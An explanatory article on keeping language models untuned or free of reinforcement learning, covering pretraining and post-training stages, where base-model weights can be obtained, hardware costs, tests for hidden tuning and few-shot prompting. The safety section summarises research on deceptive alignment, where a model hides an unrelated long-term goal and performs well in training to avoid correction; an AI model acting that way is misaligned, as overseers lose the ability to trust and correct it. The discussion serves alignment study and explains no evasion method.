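# Using untuned base models for useful work: availability, competitiveness and the option of giving up reinforcement learning

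## What an untuned base model is and why someone would keep it untuned

A base model is a large language model that has been through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet been tuned into an assistant. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude began as base models and were then trained further to follow instructions, converse, reason or use tools. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have proposed using base models for useful work without tuning them. A milder version of the proposal allows some tuning but rules out reinforcement learning (RL), which samples a model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Proponents of both versions hope that the model will remain a predictor, whose outputs are best understood as forecasts of what text comes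 next, and not become an agent that produces text to achieve some goal of its own. Models restricted in these ways are at least less convenient to use, and perhaps much less capable.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a document it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss:

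$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the sum runs over the training text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, describes the loss as the model's surprise at the actual next token. In Barolo's example, a model might give 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students" after the words "The study found that". If the document continues with "participants", that position adds −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, to the loss. "Students" would add about 3.5, and a token with a probability of 100% would add nothing. The right answer at every position is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can train on trillions of tokens. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again.

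The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, make this point against researchers who test base models on reasoning problems. In an open pretraining corpus, they found passages that give a wrong answer on purpose to explain the mistake, as good textbooks sometimes do. A base model that continues a question with a wrong option and then explains why it is wrong has made a reasonable prediction. So researchers can't assume that a base model's wrong answer is a failed attempt at the right one.

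The same gap shows up with ordinary requests. In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 as its standard model with InstructGPT, a tuned version, and illustrated the difference with the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences." GPT-3's continuation, printed in The Decoder, was a list of similar requests to explain gravity, then relativity, then the Big Bang to a 6-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth so that everyone could see them. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. A list was a reasonable continuation because a line like that could easily appear among similar lines.

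GPT-3's list is no evidence that it lacked the facts about the moon landing. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts. If so, someone with enough patience might bring out the same abilities in the untuned model.

### From base model to assistant

Developers usually get from random parameters to an assistant in five stages.

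1. Pretraining turns the network into a general predictor of text, mostly from web pages. For OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, it took 90 to 95% of the computation that went into the base model, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).
2. Mid-training keeps the same objective but moves to a smaller, selected mixture, typically with more mathematics and code, and so improves the model's predictions in those areas. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, and the mixture often includes text in the form of instructions.
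3. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. It keeps the next-token loss but counts only the tokens of the response, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Afterwards a request leads by default to an answer and no longer to more text of the same kind.
4. RL from human preferences begins with people comparing several responses to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then makes responses with high predicted scores more likely. This changes which of the many possible answers the assistant tends to give.
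5. RL on tasks with checkable answers takes its score from an automatic test, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. It makes correct answers, and the working that leads to them, more frequent.

Everything from instruction tuning onwards is called post-training, but in one recipe the model still trains mainly on next-token prediction until instruction tuning ends. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this recipe, a rerun of the later training stages on a small OLMo 2 model, and gives the objective for each stage. Through mid-training and instruction tuning, the main term is cross-entropy, the next-token loss given above. The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a substitute for RL that works from a fixed set of response pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The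 last two stages use RL proper, with a reward of ten times the automatic checker's score.

The order of training stages can vary too. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the next generation of the same family, includes a variant in which RL starts directly from the base model, so a model that skipped instruction tuning may still have had RL. A base model may also have trained on instructions before post-training begins. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a recent open model whose mid-training mixture contains question-and-answer pairs, instructions and long records of agents carrying out tasks.

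### Why a predictor might be safer

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the safety motive. A low loss shows how well a network predicts, but not how it does so. The network might contain a loose collection of heuristics, an agent whose goal is a low loss, or an agent with a different goal that predicts well during training because doing so keeps training from removing it. Hubinger and colleagues hope that it is simply a predictive model of the world.

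Hubinger and colleagues describe a base model as forecasting what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write things, websites to host them and a developer's software to collect them. To forecast its output well, a model has to represent much of what lies behind the text. A person uses the model by conditioning, which means giving it text whose likely continuation is the output they want. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced an essay on why no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it produced the opening of a report purportedly containing a full solution, though this doesn't show that the model could have written the solution itself. The example is an odd choice for illustrating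 base models, since GPT-3.5 was a tuned model, and Hubinger and colleagues report that the ARC label did not seem to work on the base version of GPT-3.

The safety argument depends on inner alignment, the problem of making sure that the trained network pursues the intended objective. Two networks that behave identically on the training data get the same loss, even if one pursues the objective the developers had in mind and the other pursues a different one that happened to call for the same behaviour. The difference may appear only later, in use. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has an unrelated long-term goal and performs well in training only because that serves the goal.

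They consider prediction the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, mainly because the goal is so simple. By contrast, to have the goal of satisfying human preferences, even a network with a perfect model of the world would need a lot of extra machinery to specify what those preferences are and where to find them. A network with a simple selfish goal that pretended to have the intended one could be more compact and score just as well, and training tends to favour compact solutions. Such deception saves little when the intended goal is prediction. Nearly all the difficulty of forecasting text lies in modelling the world, which the deceptive network would also have to do, and the instruction to output the likely next token adds almost no complexity.

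The pretraining loss also doesn't directly reward a model for bringing about long-term outcomes, and deception is useful only to a system with goals about what happens later. A model gains relatively little in pretraining from understanding its own situation, which it would need to do before it could deceive anyone about it.

None of this is an experimental result, and Hubinger and colleagues list several weak points themselves. A predictor must represent how its "camera" works, which may add enough complexity to make the deceptive shortcut plausible again. Since people plan ahead, a model that predicts them well must contain machinery for long-term planning, which later training might put to other uses. Even a true predictor can do harm, because if the most likely author of a text is a dangerous AI, it will output what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore restrict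 it to predicting humans.

Hubinger and colleagues see two possible effects of tuning. It may act as a very thorough prompt, leaving a predictor that forecasts one particular kind of text, such as the replies of a helpful assistant. Or it may produce a system that is no longer a predictor, in which case none of their methods for keeping it safe apply. They call the view that RL from human feedback has the first effect the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", and rate it plausible but uncertain. In the failure they describe, RL for helpfulness at first yields a forecast of a helpful agent. But the reward requires only the part of the forecast that gets results, so further training may strip away the rest and leave the agent's planning in direct control of the output.

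The question was still open three years later. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. This is close to the harmless reading, and they give a fair amount of evidence for it. They also say they don't know whether the Assistant accounts for everything the model does or whether some agency exists outside the character. How well the safety motive holds up against more recent evidence is discussed at the end, after the drawbacks.

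### Two tests and three policies

A safer way of building AI does little good if it takes more resources than anyone can spare or if the resulting systems are too weak to matter. Hubinger and colleagues propose two tests for this. Implementation competitiveness is whether building a system by the safer method takes about as many resources, such as computation and data, as building it by other methods. Performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system can do what rival systems can do.

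If tuning is only a kind of conditioning, the safe approach is a more careful version of what developers already do, and it passes the implementation test almost by default. If tuning stops the model from being a predictor, developers would have to stop tuning or change it substantially. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues could take some comfort from the belief that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities. OpenAI had estimated that tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. But InstructGPT dates from 2022, and its RL was based on human preferences rather than checkable tasks, so the figure is a weak guide to current assistants.

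"Keep it a base model" can mean at least three policies, and people often argue about one with evidence that bears on another.

The strictest policy is not to tune the model at all. Its parameters stay fixed after pretraining, and people steer it only by choosing what text to give it and selecting among its outputs. This policy requires the fewest assumptions about what tuning does to a predictor. Developers already produce a base model when they make an assistant, so leaving it untuned costs nothing extra, and the only question is how well it performs.

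Tuning without RL can still include instruction tuning and similar training on fixed examples. Hubinger and colleagues think supervised tuning is mostly "basically fine", since it applies the pretraining objective to more text. They make an exception for training on the model's own outputs when these have been selected for high scores. The loss is still the next-token loss, but the selection acts as a reward, and they regard the result as essentially the same as RL. DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, so it isn't RL in the sense used here, but its objective isn't prediction either, so the argument that supervised tuning continues pretraining doesn't obviously cover it.

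The loosest policy permits RL in small amounts, where "small" refers to how far the model moves from where it started. The usual brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the objective as the average of $r/c$ minus this divergence, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ a constant that sets the strength of the brake. The distribution that maximises it has a simple form:

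$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/c}$$

Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ keeps its probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Hubinger and colleagues draw on work by Korbak and co-authors, who interpret this as a Bayesian update with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that interpretation, RL with a penalty is conditioning. But the result depends heavily on the penalty's weight, $c$. Suppose the starting model answers correctly 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. The share of correct answers rises to just under 3% with $c = 1$ and to above 99% with $c = 0.1$.

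The result describes an ideal end point, and real training runs depart from it. Hubinger and colleagues note that models after RL often settle on one kind of high-scoring response and stop producing others that would score equally well, which shouldn't happen at the ideal end point. Also, in the usual recipe, as Clay and colleagues describe it, RL starts from a model that has already been instruction-tuned, so the penalty keeps the system close to an assistant and only indirectly to the base model.

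## Obtaining a base model and checking that it is untuned

The strictest of these policies requires a model that nobody has tuned. Until 2023 the simplest way to use one was through OpenAI, which let customers send text to its base models over the internet. OpenAI has since shut those models down. People now usually download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, of a published base model. Several capable ones exist, but they need expensive hardware and few companies rent them out. A model with "base" in its name may also have been trained on text that includes instructions or chatbot conversations.

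### How OpenAI withdrew its base models

Researchers most missed code-davinci-002, the base version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI announced its retirement on 20 March 2023 and shut it down on 23 March, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on prompting methods, complained on Twitter that the past year's papers in that field had all used this model, so their results would now be much harder to reproduce. OpenAI kept it running for researchers who applied through its Researcher Access Program, and an Alignment Forum post, *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, offered indirect access. *Deprecations* also lists a second shutdown date, 4 January 2024, when approved researchers presumably lost access too.

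In July 2023, OpenAI said it had no plans to release new models publicly through its older "completions" interface. That interface took any text and returned a continuation, which is the natural way to use a base model. The newer chat interface, which divides the input into messages from different speakers, already carried 97% of developers' GPT traffic. OpenAI's reasons were mostly practical. Structured prompts often gave better results, and it wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. It also said that chat formatting lowers the risk of prompt injection, in which text from an outsider passes for an instruction.

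OpenAI closed the original GPT-3 base models in January 2024 and replaced them with babbage-002 and davinci-002. Both were poor substitutes for a current model. OpenAI's page for *davinci-002* rated its intelligence "low", gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 and advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The model was not trained to follow instructions and cost $2 per million tokens. OpenAI scheduled both models to shut down on 28 September 2026, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent list, confirms that support ended that day. The recommended replacement for both is a GPT-5.6 model, and the list includes no other hosted base models.

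GPT-4 also had a base version, which OpenAI never put on general sale. Accounts differ on how hard it was to get. The person who started the discussion in *Impressions from base-GPT-4* believed that OpenAI gave access "very selectively", and a user who had it was still waiting for permission to share its outputs. A commenter on *Model access for third parties* recalled in 2026 that OpenAI had given access liberally, that most outsiders didn't care for the base model because the tuned one was so much more useful, and that a Slack message would have been enough to get it. The mention of Slack suggests the commenter meant people already in contact with OpenAI, so both accounts may be right. There was also a formal route for a time. A user of OpenAI's forum found "GPT-4 Base Access" among the options on the form for a *Researcher Access Grant*. The programme now offers up to $1,000 in credits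 for publicly available models, which no longer include a base model.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer now

OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but both are tuned. Google has published its Gemma 3 models in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, classes both families as "non-frontier", meaning that they are well behind the companies' best models. It records no public weights for Anthropic, but notes that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, employee-level access in 2024, so private arrangements are possible. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* says that the program offers safety researchers free credits for the company's "standard model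 suite" and that Anthropic gives access to some retired models in special cases. It doesn't mention base models.

Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, while researchers reply that the restrictions hamper independent evaluation, reproducibility and safety work. OpenAI's new programme gives academics access to its best assistants but does not address the request for weights. The two companies have also warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed companies stand to benefit if those models come under more scrutiny.

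The misuse argument is about releasing weights. It applies less directly to selling access to a hosted base model, since the company could still monitor use and cut customers off. Hosting still carries some risk because a base model hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. But the only reasons OpenAI gave in 2023 for ending the service were convenience, computing capacity and prompt injection, and low demand was probably the main reason.

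### The supply of open weights

Outside these three companies, more base models are available than one might expect. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published base versions of both its V4 models in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, contains one. 凤凰网科技's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Ant released two in August 2026. The American start-up Arcee AI has published two versions of its largest model from different points in training. The European Open Source AI Index lists smaller base models, including Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenEuroLLM's very recent *Prelude 9B* exists only as a base model. Modular's *Choosing the right model* gives Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base as an example of a base model.

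| Model | Date | Total parameters | Licence | Base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | MIT | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | MIT | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Modified MIT | Yes |
| Trinity Large | Early 2026 | 398 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes, from two points in training |
| Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | 124 billion | — | Yes, from three points in training |
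| Apertus | September 2025 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Prelude | Late 2026 | 9 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 0.8 billion and up | — | For some sizes |
| Kimi K3 | Mid-2026 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 License | None listed |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 975 billion | — | None listed |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A dash in the table means the licence needs checking on the model's own page. All the licences named for the base models allow commercial use, though Moonshot has added its own condition to the MIT text.

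The last two rows are a bad sign for this supply because they cover two of the largest open models. The documentation for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* covers a single model, which always reasons before answering. Moonshot trained it to run at low numerical precision (quantisation-aware training) from the supervised tuning stage onwards, so the published low-precision weights have already been tuned. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists every checkpoint of Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, and none is a base model. It is unclear whether two more recent large models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, came with a base model. Meta used to be another source, and its Llama 3.1 base model with 405 billion parameters is still in use. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without weights, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

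Low demand is also part of the problem. In late 2025, Hugging Face listed 4,700 downloads for Kimi K2's base version and 220,000 for its reasoning version. Many of the people who do want base models want to train them further rather than use them untuned. Ant, for example, released its base models after a developer asked for one, saying that such a small, cheap model would suit RL experiments.

The same article reports that in June 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. That figure compares tuned models, so it doesn't measure how far base models lag. The lag for base models is the time since the developer last published a base version, plus whatever tuning would have added.

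DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is probably the strongest base model that anyone can download, and DeepSeek's own tests give a rough idea of how it compares with tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 73.5%. Its tuned version scored 82.9% without extended reasoning and 87.5% with the maximum amount, and the best closed model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 91.0%. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for short facts, the base model scored 55.2%, close to its tuned version's best score of 57.9%. It beat GPT-5.4, at 45.3%, but was far behind Gemini, at 75.6%. The conditions weren't equal, because DeepSeek gave the base model 25 worked examples on the factual test and 5 on the exam questions. Still, the base model seems to have about as much factual knowledge as the tuned version but to be worse at applying it to problems that take several steps.

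These comparisons are also out of date. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 series. DeepSeek replaced the tuned preview with an official release in August, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. So the best base model is at least half a year old, as well as untuned.

### Memory, hardware and hosts

The first obstacle to running one of these models is memory. The weights take up the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

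$$\text{memory for weights} = N \times b$$

DeepSeek stores most of V4-Flash-Base at one byte per parameter, so its 284 billion parameters need about 284 GB of memory. Trinity Large's 398 billion parameters need about 796 GB at two bytes each, and V4-Pro-Base needs about 1.6 TB even at one byte. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token (13 billion parameters in V4-Flash-Base). This makes them faster but saves no memory, since the next token may need a different part.

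Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory. V4-Flash-Base is slightly too large for two of them, so it needs at least three, while Trinity Large needs at least six and V4-Pro-Base at least twelve. In practice, the numbers are closer to four, eight and sixteen, because software usually splits a model evenly over a power-of-two number of chips and the text being processed also takes up memory. Hugging Face likewise recommends sixteen H200s or eight of the newer B300s for Inkling, whose 975 billion parameters take up 1.95 TB at two bytes each.

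Renting is feasible for the smaller of these. Hugging Face offers a server with 768 GB of memory for $22 an hour, set up for the tuned model Inkling-Small. V4-Flash-Base would fit easily in that much memory, but Trinity Large at two bytes per parameter would need 28 GB more. With one user, Inkling-Small produces about 140 tokens a second on this machine, or half a million an hour, so a million tokens cost about $44. That is over twenty times what OpenAI charged for davinci-002. The cost per token falls steeply if the server generates many continuations at once, and people working with a base model often want many continuations of the same text.

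Models can also run at lower precision. The software company Unsloth has compressed much of Inkling to about one bit per parameter, which makes the model 86% smaller but substantially less accurate. Compression also alters the model's probabilities, a drawback for anyone who values a base model as a forecaster. A smaller model at full precision may be a better choice. At two bytes per parameter, Olmo 3 needs 64 GB and fits on one data-centre chip, while Prelude needs about 18 GB and fits on a good home graphics card. For a first try, the beginner's guide *Getting Started with Base Models* suggests an 800 MB version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which runs on an ordinary computer.

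A few companies rent out base models by the token, but most of those models are old. The same guide points to Hyperbolic for Llama 3.1 405B (2024) and Together AI for Mixtral 8x7B (2023), and OpenRouter's *Meta* listing also includes the Llama model. Listings like these disappear without much notice, so it makes sense to check that the model still responds before planning around it. Thinking Machines includes base models in Tinker, its training service, but *Model Lineup* advises customers to use them only for research or when doing the full post-training themselves. The company's newer service for running models, described in *Models & Pricing*, covers three Inkling models and no base models. None of these sources offers sampling from the DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2 or Trinity base models, so anyone who wants those should expect to rent the hardware.

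On both a host and a local server, the request has to go to a completions endpoint, which passes the text to the model unchanged. A chat endpoint wraps the text in a template, a fixed pattern of markers showing who is speaking, which changes the text the model continues.

### Why the label "base" is not enough

Developers call a model "base" if they have not yet put it through post-training. Its earlier training may still have included instructions with answers, as mid-training mixtures often do. A model trained on millions of these examples has learned that answers follow requests. A rule against RL would still allow it, because it learned this by prediction alone, but it is odd to call such a model untuned.

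Arcee AI published checkpoints of Trinity Large from before and after the later training phases, which makes the difference visible. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a run on 17 trillion tokens, in phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion. The company saved TrueBase at the end of the first phase, before adding any instruction data or annealing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Annealing gradually lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run so that the model settles, and developers tend to save their best data for that period. The checkpoint called Base comes from the end of all three phases. Arcee AI remarks that most base releases "have some instruction data baked in".

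Arcee AI's documentation is inconsistent about whether *Trinity-Large-Base* was trained on instruction data. The blog post presents the lack of such data as what sets TrueBase apart, but the page for Base also has the entry "Instruction data: None". The entry may refer only to a separate instruction-tuning stage, or it may have been copied from the TrueBase page. The Base page also repeats TrueBase's warning that the model can't handle more than about 8,000 tokens of text, although a table on the same page gives its limit as 512,000. A single entry on a model page is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained without instruction data.

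Choosing the earlier checkpoint means giving up a lot of mathematical ability but very little general knowledge. According to that page and the one for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, MMLU-Pro rose from 51.6% to 66.0% between TrueBase and Base, and the score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 48.2% to 65.2%. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose only from 81.0% to 83.3%, and WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell from 81.5% to 80.8%, which is within the margin of error. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of instruction data, because Base also trained on 70% more text, had its learning rate lowered and used a different data mixture.

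Even TrueBase was trained partly on machine-written text. Arcee AI's data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, largely by having language models rephrase existing text. The second and third training phases together contain only 7 trillion tokens, so if all the synthetic text was used, at least a trillion tokens of it were in the first phase, which TrueBase was trained on. Although a rephrased encyclopaedia article is probably harmless, its immediate author is a machine, and Hubinger and colleagues' safety argument relies on restricting a predictor to forecasting humans.

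Ant's release offers a similar choice for each of its two Ling-3.0 models: a checkpoint from after pretraining, one from after mid-training, and a final base model made by averaging several checkpoints instead of annealing. According to 凤凰网科技, the pretraining checkpoint has had neither mid-training nor post-training, so it is the closest of the three to TrueBase. Its pretraining text may still have contained instructions.

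The other source of contamination is the web itself. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have posted enormous numbers of conversations with chatbots, along with articles, homework and product descriptions that chatbots wrote. A model trained on web pages collected after that date can predict what ChatGPT would say, and will do so when given a text that looks like a chat log, even if it has never been tuned. OpenAI's davinci-002 was free of this contamination because its training data ended in 2021, and that was perhaps the best remaining reason to use it. Filters can remove the obvious cases, such as pages containing "as an AI language model", but not a chatbot's essay that somebody posted under their own name.

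Being untuned is a matter of degree. A user who only wants to avoid RL can accept nearly any model accurately labeled as a base model. A user who wants a model that predicts human writing should look for an early checkpoint trained on old web data with little synthetic text, but probably won't find all three in a strong model.

### Checking a particular model

The first thing to check is the developer's documentation, because no behavioural test can replace a record of the training. The useful details are the number of training phases, the datasets in each, the date of the web crawl, the amount of synthetic text, and any mention of instructions, conversations, reasoning traces or agent records. If the documentation lists such material, for example question-and-answer data in mid-training, that is close to conclusive evidence that the model was trained on it. The absence of any mention proves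 little, and Arcee AI's two accounts of Trinity Large show that even an explicit statement that no such data was used may need a second source.

Models with public training data are much easier to check, since a user can search the data for chat logs. OpenEuroLLM publishes Prelude's data composition, training configuration and intermediate checkpoints. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the Abu Dhabi institute IFM did much the same in September 2026 for its K2 Horizon models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

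A model's download page and files don't reliably show whether it has been tuned. Hugging Face tags Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base* as "conversational", and the model's files include a guide to calling tools, but neither shows that Moonshot tuned the base model. A missing chat template doesn't show that a model is untuned either, since DeepSeek ships V4 without a standard one and supplies separate scripts for formatting messages. Downloading from the developer's own page is safer, because anyone can tune a model and upload it again under a similar name.

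The next step is to send the model plain text through a completions endpoint, with no template, and see whether it continues the text or answers it. Good test prompts include the moon-landing request that GPT-3 continued with a list of similar requests, a question followed by a line break, and the first half of a sentence from a letter. One continuation is weak evidence, so a user should sample perhaps a hundred for each prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and count how many are direct answers. If a tuned version of the same model exists, as it does for V4-Flash, the user can run it on the same prompts for comparison.

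If the supposed base model answers nearly as often as its tuned version, it is probably either a base model whose pretraining data included a lot of instruction data or a mislabelled tuned model. The test can't distinguish the two. A moderate share of direct answers isn't suspicious, because the web is full of question-and-answer pages, where an answer usually follows a question. A model that mostly continues the prompt without answering has probably not had ordinary instruction tuning, though it might still have had narrow training that these prompts don't reveal.

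Assistant phrases such as "I'd be happy to help" are stronger evidence of tuning when they appear out of place, such as in the middle of a diary entry from 1974 or a quarrel on a motorcycle forum. In a transcript between a user and an AI, they are good predictions even for an untuned model, so they aren't evidence of tuning. A user who has the weights can test for such a phrase without waiting for it to appear, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens after each of several neutral openings and comparing the total with the tuned version's. A high total shows that the assistant's style has leaked into the model's general predictions. A lot of assistant text from the web in the training data could have the same effect, so the test is better at measuring how far the model is from a forecaster of human text than at identifying the cause.

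A user can check how the model identifies itself by giving it an opening such as "I am a language model developed by" and looking at the names it predicts. An untuned model should favour "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT", because they are the most common names in such sentences on the web, so they don't prove that the developer trained on ChatGPT's outputs, as people often assume. The model's own name, or its developer's, is a better clue, especially if the name wasn't public when the web crawl ended. Such a name can hardly have come from ordinary web pages, so it probably came from text that the developer wrote or generated. The absence of any such name shows very little, because developers can filter names out.

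A refusal can also be weak evidence of tuning. If a chat log ends with a dangerous request, a base model trained on recent web text will often predict a refusal, because an assistant in that log would probably refuse. A refusal that interrupts a story or a technical manual is stronger evidence of tuning, because the text contained no assistant. A model that never refuses might be untuned, or its developer might have tuned it to be helpful without teaching it to decline requests.

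With all these tests it helps to know how much a clean result is worth. If a behaviour occurs at a rate $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model produces a hundred continuations of a prompt without a refusal, we can be 95% confident that its refusal rate on that prompt is below about 3%. Three hundred continuations without a refusal lower that bound to about 1%. The bound doesn't apply to other prompts.

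RL on checkable tasks is the hardest kind of training to detect this way, and the most important for the policies in question. It may leave no trace of an assistant's manner. A model trained with RL on mathematics might continue a diary normally and show signs of that training only on a mathematics problem, with long working, frequent self-correction and a clearly marked final answer. Mid-training on reasoning traces teaches the same habits by ordinary prediction. Someone who accepts mid-training but not RL can't distinguish the two from the output, and has to rely on the developer's account of the training or, better, on a checkpoint saved before either could have happened.

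## Getting a base model to follow instructions by prompting

A model that passes these checks mostly doesn't do what people tell it to. Suppose the manager of a cold store wants a short account of a freezer failure, and gives a base model the line "Summarise this incident report in three points" followed by the report. As with the moon-landing request, the model predicts the rest of a document, which could be a workbook with another exercise next or a web page with a reader's comment next. A good summary comes next in only some of these documents, so the manager gets one only some of the time. The manager can fix this by writing a different document, in which a good summary clearly comes next.

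### What a bare instruction produces

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, includes a different kind of continuation from the moon-landing list. When asked what a variable in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none. It did answer the question in about half of its samples, so a model can continue the same prompt as different kinds of document.

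How often this happens depends on the model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or continued it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which they call a "nearly pure" base model, answered least often. It answered more often when the question appeared inside a short description of an assistant that solves problems. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time even without surrounding text, probably because their pretraining data contained questions joined to answers.

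A small change to the prompt can make a large difference because tuned and untuned models favour the same next word at most points in an answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, checked how a base Llama 2 model ranked each token in a tuned version's answers. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly near the start of answers and in stylistic words such as "Thank" and "However". Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest of an answer.

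This test favors the base model, which was given the tuned model's answer up to each position. Even so, a 200-token answer would have about 16 places where the tuned model's token was outside the base model's top three, and one wrong token can turn the rest of the text into a different document.

### Building the document

The first step is to choose a type of document in which the wanted output comes next and the author is competent. For the cold store, an incident register will do:

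```
NORTHFIELD COLD STORE: INCIDENT REGISTER
After each report the duty manager adds a summary of three points,
one sentence each, using only facts stated in the report.
```

REPORT 1
(full text of an earlier report)
SUMMARY OF REPORT 1
1. The door of freezer 2 stood open from 01:10 to 03:40 on 4 March.
2. No alarm sounded because a contractor had disconnected it.
3. The store discarded 600 kg of fish.
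=====
REPORT 2
(full text of another earlier report)
SUMMARY OF REPORT 2
(three points in the same style)
=====
REPORT 3
(the report that needs a summary)
SUMMARY OF REPORT 3
1.
```

The author of this document is a human manager. Many published prompts instead present a conversation with an AI assistant. That also works, but the model is then forecasting what an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to restrict predictors to forecasting humans, so anyone who keeps a model untuned for their reasons should prefer a document with a human author.

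The second step is to add solved examples, here Reports 1 and 2. This is called few-shot prompting, and a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt is called in-context learning. The examples need to be good. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested different kinds of examples on MT-Bench, a set of two-part requests on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. With six well-chosen examples, the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first part. When the answers were shifted by one, so that each followed the wrong question, it scored 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples. With the answers but no questions, it scored 6.98. So the answers alone teach the model much of the style, but mismatched pairs teach it that answers have nothing to do with questions.

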